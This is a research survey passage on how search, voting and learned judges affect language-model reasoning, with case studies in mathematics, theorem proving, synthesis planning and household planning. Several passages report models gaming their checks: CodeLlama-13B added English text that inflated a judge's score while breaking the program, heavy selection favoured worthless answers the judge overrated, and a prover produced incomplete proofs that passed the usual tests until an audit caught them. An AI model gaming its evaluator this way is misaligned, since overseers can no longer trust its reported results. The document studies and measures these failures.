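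Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found this failure in a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Two blocks of n pieces have to swap places along a row by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The models again received the full strategy and made one move per call. These are the success rates for GPT-5.2 at low reasoning effort:

| n | Moves | One answer per move | Voting, lead of three | LEAD |
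|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 0% | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 0% | 80% |

Length alone can't explain the results with voting, because the model nearly always completed 288 moves but never completed 255. Pushkin and Abbé traced the failures to a few hard positions. The model almost never made a mistake on most moves, but at n = 15 it was wrong more than half the time on some of them. One such move is enough to ruin the whole run, and it may not show in the average error rate. In Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, they found that errors were uniformly rare.

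The LEAD method collects several answers for each move and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight-move sequences from both the current position and the previous one. LEAD discards any sequence that contradicts the moves already made, then chooses the current move by a vote among the rest. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move can lead to a contradiction that the model detects and corrects in the same answer.

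LEAD can do worse than plain voting. With a Qwen model at n = 14, it succeeded in 84% of runs, compared with 100% for voting. LEAD also accepts a mistake if all the initial answers share it, and it can't undo an accepted move.

The hard positions differed between models, so Pushkin and Abbé suggest that combining models could help. Any benefit depends on how often the models make the same mistakes. A variance formula in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) implies that N votes with an average correlation of ρ are equivalent to only N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent votes. At a correlation of 0.2, a hundred votes are equivalent to fewer than five independent ones.

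Different models often make the same mistakes on factual questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% if they chose at random. This agreement was more common among more accurate models. Some of it may come from mistakes in the answer key, since good models would then agree on a correct answer that was marked wrong.

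*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, less than the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer but the vote didn't select it.

In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models on five sets of problems with their reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. For example, the chance rose from 38% to 51% for the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems. But reasoning reduced the average share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 37% to 14%. A better model therefore has fewer problems on which voting can fail, but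 its remaining mistakes are harder for voting to detect.

### Three meanings of reliability

When search is said to make a system "more reliable", this can mean that the system gives fewer wrong answers, solves more problems, or varies less between runs. A change can improve one of these without improving the others.

To give fewer wrong answers, a system has to catch more of them or make fewer. In the table of retries above, lowering the false acceptance rate from 5% to 0% raises the share of right results from 61% to 100%. The search also finishes within five attempts slightly less often, because it no longer stops early on wrong answers. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts the wrong answers a method corrects separately from the right answers it spoils, because a net score can hide the errors a method introduces.

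Retries and alternative splits help most with finding answers, which is the main part of solving more problems. LEVER solved more Putnam problems than the NearAI agent for the same budget. This gain came entirely from finding more proofs, because Lean would have rejected a wrong proof from either system.

A system is steady if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents based on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each of a set of web research and customer service tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and agents that could solve a task often failed on some attempts. If an agent succeeds on 70% of attempts, it has a 99.8% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but only a 17% chance of succeeding in all five.

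Rabanser and colleagues measure the consistency of outcomes on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. They tested ordinary agent loops without a search over splits. With an exact checker and enough retries, such a search would always solve any subgoal that the model can sometimes solve, but the number of attempts would still vary. At p = 0.5, one subgoal in 32 would need more than five attempts.

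Voting usually makes answers more consistent, even when it makes them less accurate. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 answers from two small models to each of 198 graduate-level science questions. Compared with a single answer, voting lowered the chance of being right on 56.6% of the questions for one model and 65.7% for the other. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% and from 27.3% to 31.3%, because it improved a lot on a minority of questions. On many of the others, the model had sometimes found the right answer by chance, and voting made it give the same wrong answer more often.

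## What happens when the judge of each branch can be wrong?

Unlike voting, which compares finished answers, a tree search also has to compare unfinished ones, because completing every branch would take too much computation. When no fixed rule can tell a promising branch from a hopeless one, the search relies on a learned judge. If the judge underrates a good branch, the search may drop the only route to a solution, and if it overrates a bad one, the search may waste computation there or return a wrong answer.

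### Tree of Thoughts

The best-known example is Tree of Thoughts, the search over partial solutions that Yao and colleagues introduced in 2023. Adapting it to a task involves four choices:

1. **How much text counts as one step.** In the Game of 24, a step is one equation. It should be small enough for the model to suggest good candidates and large enough for the model to judge them.
2. **How the model proposes steps.** It can write several candidates independently, which suits long and varied steps. For short steps, it can list them all in one reply, which avoids duplicates.
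3. **How the model judges the results.** It can rate each partial solution separately, or compare several and vote for the most promising.
4. **Which search algorithm to use.** The breadth-first version extends all its current partial solutions by one step, keeps the best few results and discards the rest for good. The depth-first version starts with the most promising branch and backtracks if its rating falls too low.

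For the Game of 24, Yao and colleagues used the breadth-first version, with GPT-4 as both proposer and judge. Here are four possible first steps for the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13:

| First step | Numbers left | Can they make 24? |
|---|---|---|
| 13 − 9 = 4 | 4, 4, 10 | Yes, (10 − 4) × 4 |
| 10 − 4 = 6 | 6, 9, 13 | Yes, (13 − 9) × 6 |
| 4 + 9 = 13 | 10, 13, 13 | No |
| 10 − 9 = 1 | 1, 4, 13 | No |

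GPT-4 lists steps like these and rates each set of remaining numbers as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". It does this by trying a few calculations and checking whether the numbers are too large or too small. It rates each set three times, and the search keeps the five best-rated sets. Two more rounds complete the answer, (13 − 9) × (10 − 4).

Keeping several candidates protects the search from some of the judge's mistakes. Suppose GPT-4 rates a dead end that leaves 10, 13 and 13 above the two good options. A search that keeps only the top candidate loses the game, but one that keeps five can carry the good options into the next round, where the judge's task is easier because fewer numbers remain.

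These are GPT-4's results on 100 relatively hard games:

| Method | Games solved |
|---|---|
| One chain of reasoning steps | 4.0% |
| Most common answer from 100 chains | 9.0% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping one candidate | 45% |
| At least one right answer in 100 chains | 49% |
| Tree of Thoughts, keeping five candidates | 74% |

Most of the single chains had already failed at the first step, so it makes sense that comparing first steps helped so much. The fairest comparison is between 74% for Tree of Thoughts and 49% for 100 chains, because their costs per game are comparable, at $0.74 and $0.47. The 49% figure assumes that something can pick out the right answer, which a few lines of code can do in this puzzle.

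GPT-4 judged its own branches, but Yao and colleagues decided that a solution would consist of three equations, had the model list the remaining numbers after each one, and chose how many candidates to keep. The result therefore shows that GPT-4 could search within a good framework, but it doesn't show whether the model could devise one.

The quality of the proposals mattered more than that of the judging. The system solved 64% of the games when GPT-4 proposed steps and the weaker GPT-3.5 judged them, but 31% when the roles were reversed.

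Yao and colleagues tested a depth-first search on 20 small crosswords. The search abandoned a branch if GPT-4 judged any remaining clue impossible to fill. It solved four crosswords and got 60% of the words right, compared with less than 16% for GPT-4 without search. But GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct words that it didn't recognise. For example, it took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a misspelling of "agenda".

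When Yao and colleagues stopped the search from abandoning branches, it reached the correct solution to four crosswords, including three that the original version had missed. However, it submitted only one of those solutions, because its rule for choosing a final answer passed over the others. It also got fewer words right overall, so using the faulty judge to abandon branches still worked better than not abandoning any.

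Asking GPT-4 for more ratings probably wouldn't have saved "agend", because extra samples don't remove a systematic error, as *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* notes.

### How accurate does the judge need to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how a search's results depend on its judge. They tested two tasks: turning plain-language questions into SQL database queries, and solving school mathematics problems by writing short Python programs. CodeLlama-13B proposed the programs, and the researchers compared three ways of using a judge's scores:

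- *Re-ranking* samples a few complete programs and returns the one with the highest score.
- *Iterative correction* revises a program for up to ten rounds, guided by the scores.
- *Tree search* builds a program one piece at a time. It has the proposer complete each candidate, so that the judge always scores whole programs.

"When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning? It Depends on the Discriminator" simulates judges of different accuracy by inverting the true score some of the time. Re-ranking improved steadily as the judge became more accurate. Tree search did worse than both re-ranking and iterative correction when the judge was at most 80% accurate, then improved sharply and began to beat them at 90%. It also took at least 10 to 20 times as long as the other two methods.

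Real judges mostly fell short of that level. The table shows the share of correct queries on Spider, one of the two SQL collections, using a judge the researchers trained for the task. Without a judge, CodeLlama-13B scored 62.3%.

| Judge | Re-ranking | Tree search |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 61.5% | 56.0% |
| Trained model that also sees the result of running each query | 70.3% | 67.5% |
| Simulated perfect judge | 71.0% | 76.2% |

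Running the queries helped because the judges often preferred ones that failed to run. CodeLlama-13B did this in half of a sample of 50 wrong judgements. Scoring such queries zero and showing the trained judge the output of the others raised its accuracy on Spider from 69.7% to 88.5%.

Even then, tree search sometimes committed to a partial query that the judge had scored too high and hardly explored anything else. It failed on 28 questions that re-ranking got right. In 17 of them, the judge had scored a wrong query above a correct one. In the other 11, the search stopped before finding a correct query.

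GPT-4 Turbo did pass the 90% mark, ranking the correct program above the wrong one in 93.8% of the mathematics comparisons. Chen and colleagues didn't run tree search with it because of the cost. Their results therefore show that the cheaper judges of early 2024 were too weak for tree search, but don't show whether the best ones were too.

*When Reasoning Beats Scale* (Anjum, 2025) tested a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters as the judge on the same 400 Spider questions. Re-ranking with this judge produced 56.0% correct queries, compared with 54.0% for the much larger CodeLlama-13B. But when the reasoning model compared a correct query with a wrong one, it picked the correct one only 51% of the time. Discarding queries that couldn't run raised this to 78%, while letting the model reason for longer than 1,024 tokens added less than 0.4%. Anjum didn't test tree search, but the experiment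 again suggests that a simple fixed check can help more than letting the judge reason for longer.

### Comparisons with plain sampling

A search guided by a judge can beat independent sampling with a small budget and fall behind it with a larger one. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares independent sampling with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial solutions at each step, by how often at least one of the final solutions is right. The table shows the search's advantage in percentage points, with DeepSeekMath 7B as the proposer and a judge trained to predict whether a partial solution will succeed.

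| Problems from the MATH collection | One final solution | 32 final solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 |

When the model generates only one solution, the judge steers it away from obvious mistakes. With 32 solutions, independent sampling tries many different approaches, while the search keeps only those the judge rates highly. Yu and colleagues traced 77% to 89% of the search's failures to steps where the judge discarded every partial solution that could still have succeeded. The search did worst on hard problems, where it should be most useful.

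This measure favours independent sampling because it gives full credit if any of the 32 answers is right, even if nothing can identify the right one. That is reasonable when a checker is available. Without one, the system has to choose an answer, and it is better to measure whether the chosen answer is right.

Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, compared sampling with tree search on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter model and a judge trained to score reasoning steps. Sampling eight complete solutions and taking the one with the highest final score gave 72.7% accuracy. Beam search reached 71.9% and Monte Carlo tree search 71.2%. These differences were not statistically significant, but the two searches generated considerably more text. A search that always expanded the highest-scoring partial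 solution reached only 46.0%.

The judge was least reliable early in a solution, where the search depended on it most. Its scores correlated with the correctness of the final answer at about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but at 0.37 ten steps earlier. Re-ranking uses only the scores of complete solutions, so the less reliable early scores don't affect it.

The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang et al., 2026) concludes that tree search works best when the final answer can be reliably verified, as in mathematics and programming. The survey advises against it in three situations: when the judge's scores correlate poorly with correctness, when the problem is short or easy, and when judging uses so much of the budget that little remains for exploration. In those cases, it recommends re-ranking or a small vote.

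Wei and colleagues report typical gains of 10% to 40% in mathematics and programming, but they compare search with a single answer, which takes far less computation. They also recommend separately reporting the computation used for proposing, judging and checking, which would make it easier to tell whether a gain comes from the search or from the extra computation.

Search can still help when the learned judge is imperfect. *OPTS-TTPO* (2026) describes a tree search that beat independent sampling at equal budgets, whether it chose where to branch using a verifier or a learned judge. With the same limit on search, the average gain in reward was 0.119 with the verifier and 0.025 with the judge, though the results didn't improve steadily on every benchmark.

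### Why more search can make things worse

A search that returns the highest-scoring answer selects for the judge's overestimates as well as for real quality. As the number of candidates grows, so does the chance that at least one has a flaw that the judge scores as a strength.

Suppose a judge scores 99% of answers exactly right, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The other 1% are worthless, but the judge gives them a perfect score of 1. If the search returns the answer with the highest score, the averages are:

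| Candidates | Score of the chosen answer | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| 50 | 0.93 | 0.53 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

At first, the answers improve as the search has more candidates to choose from. Beyond a certain point, the search almost always finds a worthless answer with a perfect score. Someone who saw only the scores would think the system was still improving.

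*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. The paper proves that, for a broad class of selection methods, true quality can change direction at most once as selection becomes stronger. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. If quality starts to fall after rising, stronger selection can't reverse the decline.

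The judge's errors can do more harm in a tree search, which selects at every step and builds on its earlier choices. Some methods also show the proposer its highest-scoring earlier attempts. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (2025) warns that a biased judge can then steer later attempts towards the same flaw.

In Chen and colleagues' mathematics experiment, CodeLlama-13B both revised the programs and judged them. The model often copied a program unchanged and added an explanation in English. The explanation repeated words from the problem, which raised the judge's score, but the result could no longer run as a program. Accuracy was 10.2%, compared with 39.4% for a single attempt without a judge. When the researchers gave programs that couldn't run a score of zero, accuracy rose to 42.2%.

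### Searching without a separate judge

Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, replace the judge with the probabilities that the proposer assigns to its own steps. This saves the extra model calls that a judge needs. Their method, an adaptation of Levin tree search, always expands the partial solution with the lowest cost:

cost = number of steps so far / probability of those steps

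For example, suppose a model suggests two first steps, with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.49. Their scores are 1/0.51 ≈ 1.96 and 1/0.49 ≈ 2.04, so the search expands the first, which has the lower score. If that leads to two continuations with a probability of 0.5 each, each continuation scores 2/(0.51 × 0.5) ≈ 7.84. The other first step now has a much lower score, so the search switches to it. A depth-first search would explore everything below the first step before trying the second.

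The formula also limits how many expansions the search needs to reach a finished answer. The limit is the lowest cost of any finished answer in the sampled tree. If one of those answers takes four steps and has a probability of 0.1, the search needs at most 4/0.1 = 40 expansions. With three suggestions per expansion, the model generates at most 120 steps.

This guarantee is only that the search will reach a finished answer, which may be wrong. The limit on expansions can also be very large, because the probability of a step is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. If each of the four steps has 30 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each, the limit is more than a million expansions. In practice, the search ends when it has used up a fixed budget of model calls.

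Pendurkar and Sharon tested the method on logic questions, block-stacking plans and sorting, using four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It did at least as well as depth-first search in all 28 comparisons. The largest gain was on the logic questions with Llama 3.1 8B, where accuracy rose from 49.0% to 70.4%. The experiments didn't include re-ranking or independent sampling, so they show that the method is a better way to search small trees, but not whether searching is worthwhile. The search can still miss an answer that the model rates as unlikely, because the model's own ratings guide it.

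### Limiting the judge's influence

Another remedy is to give the judge's highest scores less weight. In the example with 500 candidates, suppose we cap the judge's scores at 0.8. The worthless answers then tie with every answer whose quality is 0.8 or more. If the search chooses at random among the ties, it picks a worthless answer only about 8% of the time, and the average quality of its choice is about 0.78 instead of 0.01.

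*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) tested a cap on the scores of a learned judge that rated each token as a model responded to general writing requests. When the judge strongly influenced the output, capping its scores led to responses that GPT-4 preferred more often. With the tightest cap, quality no longer declined as the judge's influence grew. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4 is itself a learned judge and the requests were not problems with a right answer.

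Khalaf and colleagues suggest choosing answers partly at random, so that a high score makes an answer more likely to be chosen but doesn't guarantee it. They also give a procedure for finding where true quality peaks. In their experiments, this avoided the decline and did better than always taking the top score. But the procedure needs answers whose true quality is already known, and these may be hard to get for the open-ended tasks that depend most on a learned judge.

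The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also recommends controlling how strongly the score affects the choice instead of searching harder. It notes that weaker selection can't fix a score that is unreliable to begin with.

### Adding a fixed check

If a task has a fixed check, using it is usually the better remedy. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test of this on the Game of 24. A model solved 5% of the games with one answer and 3% when it criticised and revised its own answers. When a program checked the answers instead, the model solved 36% or 38%, depending on the type of feedback. As a judge, the model accepted 10.4% of wrong answers and rejected 20.7% of right ones. Wrong rejections also do harm, because they lead the model to change a right answer.

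A learned judge can still be useful alongside a checker. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Bodla and Yang, 2026) combines the two in a Monte Carlo tree search for Lean proofs. A model suggests subgoals in ordinary language, and a learned judge scores them. The prover then attempts the whole proof several times with each subgoal as a guide, and the share of attempts that Lean accepts counts towards the subgoal's value.

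To see how much each signal contributed, the researchers also ran the search with the judge's scores alone. Lean checked the final proofs in every case. These are the results on the miniF2F competition problems with 32 proof attempts per problem:

| Prover | No search | Search guided by the judge | Search guided by the judge and Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B | 75.2% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
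| Goedel-Prover-V2-8B | 82.4% | 81.6% | 84.2% |

The search did slightly worse than writing whole proofs independently when only the judge guided it, and slightly better when it also used Lean's results. The same pattern held with 64 attempts. These differences are small, but they fit the earlier evidence that search helps when something reliable guides it. The gain was larger on Putnam problems, where the Goedel prover solved 26 of 659 with the full search and 18 without search.

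Using a different model as the judge had mixed results. The Goedel prover's score rose from 84.2% to 86.1% when DeepSeek's prover judged the subgoals, but fell to 82.7% when Kimina did. A second model may catch mistakes the first would miss, but it may also be a worse judge.

In this system, as with LEAP's reviewer, a wrong judgement can make the search miss a proof, but it can't make Lean accept a false one as long as the check is run properly.

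### Auditing accepted proofs

A search can also exploit weaknesses in the software around a checker. Bodla and Yang found that DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B sometimes produced incomplete Putnam proofs that passed the usual tests. They caught these with a kernel-level audit, which lists every assumption a finished theorem depends on.

| Method | Problems apparently solved | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|
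| No search, 32 attempts | 13 | 9 |
| No search, 128 attempts | 18 | 10 |
| Search, 32 attempts | 27 | 16 |
| Search, 128 attempts | 44 | 25 |

Without search, going from 32 to 128 attempts seemed to solve five more problems, but the audit confirmed a net gain of only one. The search found more valid proofs and more invalid ones than independent attempts did. At 128 attempts, the audit rejected 43% of the solutions found with search and 44% of those found without it. Bodla and Yang therefore don't blame the search for the invalid proofs, which came from a known weakness of this prover. But without the audit, the search's advantage at 128 attempts would have looked like 26 problems instead of 15.

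Bodla and Yang audited every accepted proof from all three provers and found no invalid ones from the other two. The audit needs only one more run of Lean for each accepted proof. It checks only what a proof depends on, so a correct proof of a mistranslated theorem would still pass.

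## Has the design worked outside mathematics?

The design matured in chemistry before language models were good enough to use it. Planners for simulated homes and for tasks stated in ordinary language mostly use only part of it, either searching or splitting the problem, but not both.

### Planning a synthesis backwards

Chemists often plan how to make a molecule by working backwards. They look for a reaction that would produce the target from simpler molecules, called precursors, and repeat this for each precursor until they can buy everything that remains. This method, called *retrosynthesis*, has the structure of an AND/OR tree. Each molecule is a goal, and each reaction is a split because it needs all its precursors. A molecule in a supplier's catalogue counts as solved.

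Take the painkiller paracetamol, and suppose the catalogue contains acetic anhydride and 4-nitrophenol but none of the other molecules below:

- Goal: paracetamol
  - Reaction A: combine 4-aminophenol with acetic anhydride
    - Acetic anhydride: in the catalogue
    - 4-aminophenol: make it from 4-nitrophenol, which is in the catalogue
  - Reaction B: rearrange the atoms of a compound called an oxime
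    - The oxime: not in the catalogue

Reaction A leads to a complete route. A real target may have thousands of possible reactions at each step, so a neural network has to pick out the promising ones.

*Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2017; published in *Nature* in 2018) describes an influential system of this kind. A program extracted about 300,000 general rules from 12.4 million published reactions, and Monte Carlo tree search applied them using three neural networks. The first network ranks the rules for a given molecule and keeps at most 50. The second rejects reactions that seem unlikely to work. The third quickly completes a plan by sampling reactions, which gives a rough estimate of how promising the current position is.

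The network that rejects reactions needed examples of failed reactions, which chemists seldom publish. Segler and colleagues therefore generated 100 million presumed failures, such as reactions at the wrong site on a molecule. They note that actually checking a reaction requires either a laboratory experiment or a quantum-chemical calculation, which usually takes longer than the experiment.

The system found synthesis routes for 95% of 497 molecules first reported after the training data ended, compared with 84% for a best-first search guided by the same ranking network. In a double-blind test, 45 chemists compared its routes for nine molecules with published routes of the same length. They chose the system's route 57% of the time, which was not a significant preference. The test measured how plausible the routes looked and did not check whether they worked.

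### Retro*

Each node in that system's tree held the whole set of molecules still to be made. *Retro\** (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) instead gave every molecule and every reaction its own node, so the planner could estimate the cost of making each molecule separately.

Like AO*, Retro* adds up the costs along each route and always works on the route with the lowest estimated total. The cost of a reaction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the ranking network assigns to it, and a molecule in the catalogue has a cost of zero. A small neural network, trained on about 300,000 routes built from patented reactions, estimates the cost of every other molecule.

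For paracetamol, suppose the network gives reaction A a probability of 0.6 and reaction B 0.3:

| | Reaction | Precursors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, at first | 0.51 | 0 + 0.40 | 0.91 |
| B | 1.20 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| A, after expanding 4-aminophenol | 0.51 | 0 + 0.36 | 0.87 |

The search starts with A and finds that 4-nitrophenol gives 4-aminophenol in a reaction with probability 0.7, or a negative log probability of 0.36. The route is now complete, with a combined probability of 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. That number reflects how well the steps match patterns in published chemistry, not the chance that the synthesis will succeed.

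Chen and colleagues compared planners on about 190 molecules from patents, allowing each planner 500 calls to the ranking network:

| Method | Molecules solved |
|---|---|
| Retro* | 86.8% |
| Retro* with all estimates set to 0 | 79.5% |
| A depth-first version of proof-number search | 55.3% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 33.7% |
| Greedy depth-first search | 22.6% |

Retro* kept most of its lead without the learned estimates, so the gain came mainly from the tree and the cost rules. But Chen and colleagues tested only molecules with a known route in which every reaction was among the network's top 50 suggestions. Because those suggestions always included a solution, the experiment tested search order rather than the network's ability to propose reactions.

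### When the proposer is the limit

The proposer matters more on harder molecules. In *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*, Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested planners on 1,098 natural products, many with intricate ring structures. AiZynthFinder, an open-source planner that draws on a fixed library of reaction rules, solved only 13.8% of them with up to 30 minutes per molecule. It solved 80% of a control group of simpler molecules, so the low score wasn't due to a faulty set-up.

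In Armstrong and colleagues' system, SynthEx, a language model proposes several strategies and writes each reaction as a list of changes to atoms and bonds. A program applies the changes, and other language-model calls criticise and repair the route. SynthEx alone solved 25.0% of the molecules. A brief AiZynthFinder search for ways to make the remaining precursors raised the total to 63.9%. The language model had supplied splits missing from the library, which left problems simple enough for AiZynthFinder to solve.

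Language models can also propose more than one step at a time. In *AOT\** (Song, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a model writes a whole route and a program places its steps in an AND/OR tree, where the search can keep the useful parts and replace the rest. *Solvent* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model of the same name that works without an external search. The model writes a route, looks up the starting materials and revises the route over several turns. With its budget spread over independent attempts, it solved 97.4% of the Retro\* test molecules, while the best search-based planner in the comparison solved 92.1%.

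### Complete routes that don't work

In most of these tests, "solved" means that the route ends in molecules someone can buy. By that measure, planners are already useful to industry. *AiZynthFinder 4.0*, a 2024 report on the planner's use at the drug company AstraZeneca, says that it solved 80% of about 65,000 molecules designed by the company's chemists. But a route that meets this standard can still contain an impossible reaction.

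Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ReTRACE*, measured the difference with an audit that combines fixed structural checks and a language model's review of each step. One chemist reviewed 59 of the routes and agreed with the audit on 57, but the chemist knew what was being tested, and the routes covered only six molecules.

Their system, ReTRACE, reverses the usual roles. Specialised neural networks propose the reactions, and a language model acts as controller, choosing which molecule to split and when to backtrack. The table shows how often each planner's first-choice route passed the audit:

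| Planner | Retro* test molecules | 30 complex molecules |
|---|---|---|
| Retro* | 73.7% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol writing routes directly | 32.1% | 30.0% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.8% | 76.7% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.9% | 96.7% |

Retro* found complete routes for 86.7% of the complex molecules, and more than a third of those routes failed the audit. ReTRACE with GPT-5.6 Sol returned a route for every molecule in both sets, but many of its first-choice routes also failed the audit. Each planner used its own computing budget, so the comparison doesn't show which makes better use of the same amount of computation.

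Without the specialised networks, ReTRACE's score with Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 70.4% to 42.3% on the Retro* molecules. When at least two of the networks had proposed a step, it failed the audit less than 2% of the time, compared with 28.6% when only one had. A larger budget for reasoning and search didn't improve GPT-5.6 Sol's results.

Some of the failures look avoidable. Xie and colleagues found that carbon atoms appeared from nowhere or vanished in about 23% of the failed routes they analysed, and they suggest adding a fixed check that counts atoms before the system accepts a route.

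### In the laboratory

Chemists have made molecules using computer-planned routes, usually after changing the routes. Latendresse, Malerich and colleagues (2023) evaluated 12 of their planner's routes in the laboratory and report in *SynRoute* that the overall strategy was feasible for every compound. *ChemBART* (2026) describes the synthesis of one drug candidate. Most of the suggested reaction conditions worked readily, but the best results required expert knowledge and further optimisation.

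Xie and colleagues report making two compounds after chemists revised ReTRACE's plans. One plan left an acid group exposed that could have reacted in place of the intended group. It also joined two bulky pieces late in the synthesis, when the yield would have been low. The chemists protected the acid group and moved the joining step to the start. They kept most of the other plan but changed some of the starting materials and conditions.

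SynthEx's plan for the alkaloid melonine shows how hard such problems are to spot on paper. Its key step closes a ring in a way that an expert group had tried without success, because two parts of their molecule crowded each other. SynthEx's version has a double bond where theirs had a single one, which should leave more room. That group's leader, who is one of SynthEx's authors, thinks it could work, but the team has not tested it yet.

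Even a sound route leaves chemists with many decisions to make in the lab. *Vibe synthesis* (2026) describes a system that helped chemists repeat a ten-step synthesis of catharanthine, a precursor of cancer drugs. The route was published in 1987, but the system still recorded 722 actions in carrying it out, and people chose or revised some of the conditions it proposed.

None of these experiments measures how often a planner's route works exactly as written. To find out, chemists would have to attempt a large sample of routes without correcting them first.

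### Planning in simulated homes

Household tasks have much clearer rules than chemistry. A robot can't put an apple into a closed fridge, and a program can check this without an experiment. Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents*, built an agent that uses such rules in two simulators, VirtualHome and ALFWorld. It works in two phases:

1. A model that handles both images and text explores the rooms and records the facts the task depends on, such as which cupboard holds the mug.
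2. A language model writes a plan from those facts. At every token, a program blocks any continuation that couldn't become a possible action. Monte Carlo tree search compares the continuations that remain, using standard formulas from automated planning to estimate how far each one leaves the agent from its goal.

The rules are written in PDDL, a standard language for stating what each action requires and what it changes. If the rules and the recorded facts are right, every action in the plan is possible. The agent then carries out the plan without looking again.

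The system searches over sequences of actions, as in Tree of Thoughts, rather than over ways to split the problem. Its designers built in the only decomposition, which separates looking from planning.

To see what each part of the planning phase contributed, Albinhassan and colleagues gave several versions of it the same recorded facts. These are the success rates with a 27-billion-parameter model:

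| Planning method | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.0% | 15.4% |
| Model alone, with extended reasoning | 59.0% | 16.9% |
| Rules only | 98.5% | 32.3% |
| Search only | 99.0% | 29.2% |
| Rules and search | 99.0% | 95.5% |

In VirtualHome, where successful plans had at most eight actions, adding either search or rules that exclude impossible actions was enough. In ALFWorld, where plans had as many as 30 actions, the agent needed both. The rules don't exclude useless actions. Search can compare the consequences of different actions, but without the rules, much of the search goes to plans that can't be carried out.

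With the full method, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 94.5% and 90.3%, compared with 62.5% and 26.9% for the 27-billion-parameter model when it chose one action at a time from camera images. Most of the full method's failures came from the exploration phase, for example when the model overlooked a fork that blended into a tabletop.

The results depend on conditions that wouldn't hold in a real home. People wrote the rules in advance, and a program read each goal from the benchmark's formal annotations instead of interpreting a spoken request. The ablations also don't show how much the language model contributes to the planning phase, because none of them replaces it with a classical planner using the same rules.

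### Tasks in ordinary language

Many systems for ordinary-language tasks split problems recursively but don't search over the splits. Zebaze, Sagot and Bawden (2024) state in *Tree of Problems* that their method does no such search. It divides a problem into smaller versions of itself, has a model solve the smallest ones, and merges the answers from the bottom up. For example, to sort a list of 32 numbers, it sorts shorter lists and merges them.

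With GPT-3.5, splitting the lists into parts led to 68% of them being sorted correctly, compared with 17% for Tree of Thoughts and 2% for a single chain of reasoning. Splitting works well here because the parts are independent and the way to combine them is obvious.

Another task was to join the last letters of 16 names. A single chain of reasoning was right 25.2% of the time. Splitting the list into two groups of eight raised this to 44.4%. The model got lists of eight right 66.2% of the time, so if errors in the two groups were independent, it would get both right about 44% of the time (0.662²). Splitting the list into pairs raised the score to 85.8%.

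On other tasks the method did not beat the best simpler alternative. It scored three to five percentage points lower than a single chain of reasoning on counting objects, multi-step arithmetic and evaluating logical expressions. On alphabetical sorting it scored 83.1%, against 61.9% for a single chain, but the model scored 83.7% when it answered directly without reasoning steps.

ADaPT, which Prasad, Koller and colleagues introduced in 2023, splits a task only after a language model has attempted the whole task and reported failure. The model then writes a short plan of subtasks joined by "and" or "or", and the system treats each subtask in the same way, up to a depth limit. This avoids splitting easy tasks, but it relies on the model to detect its own failures.

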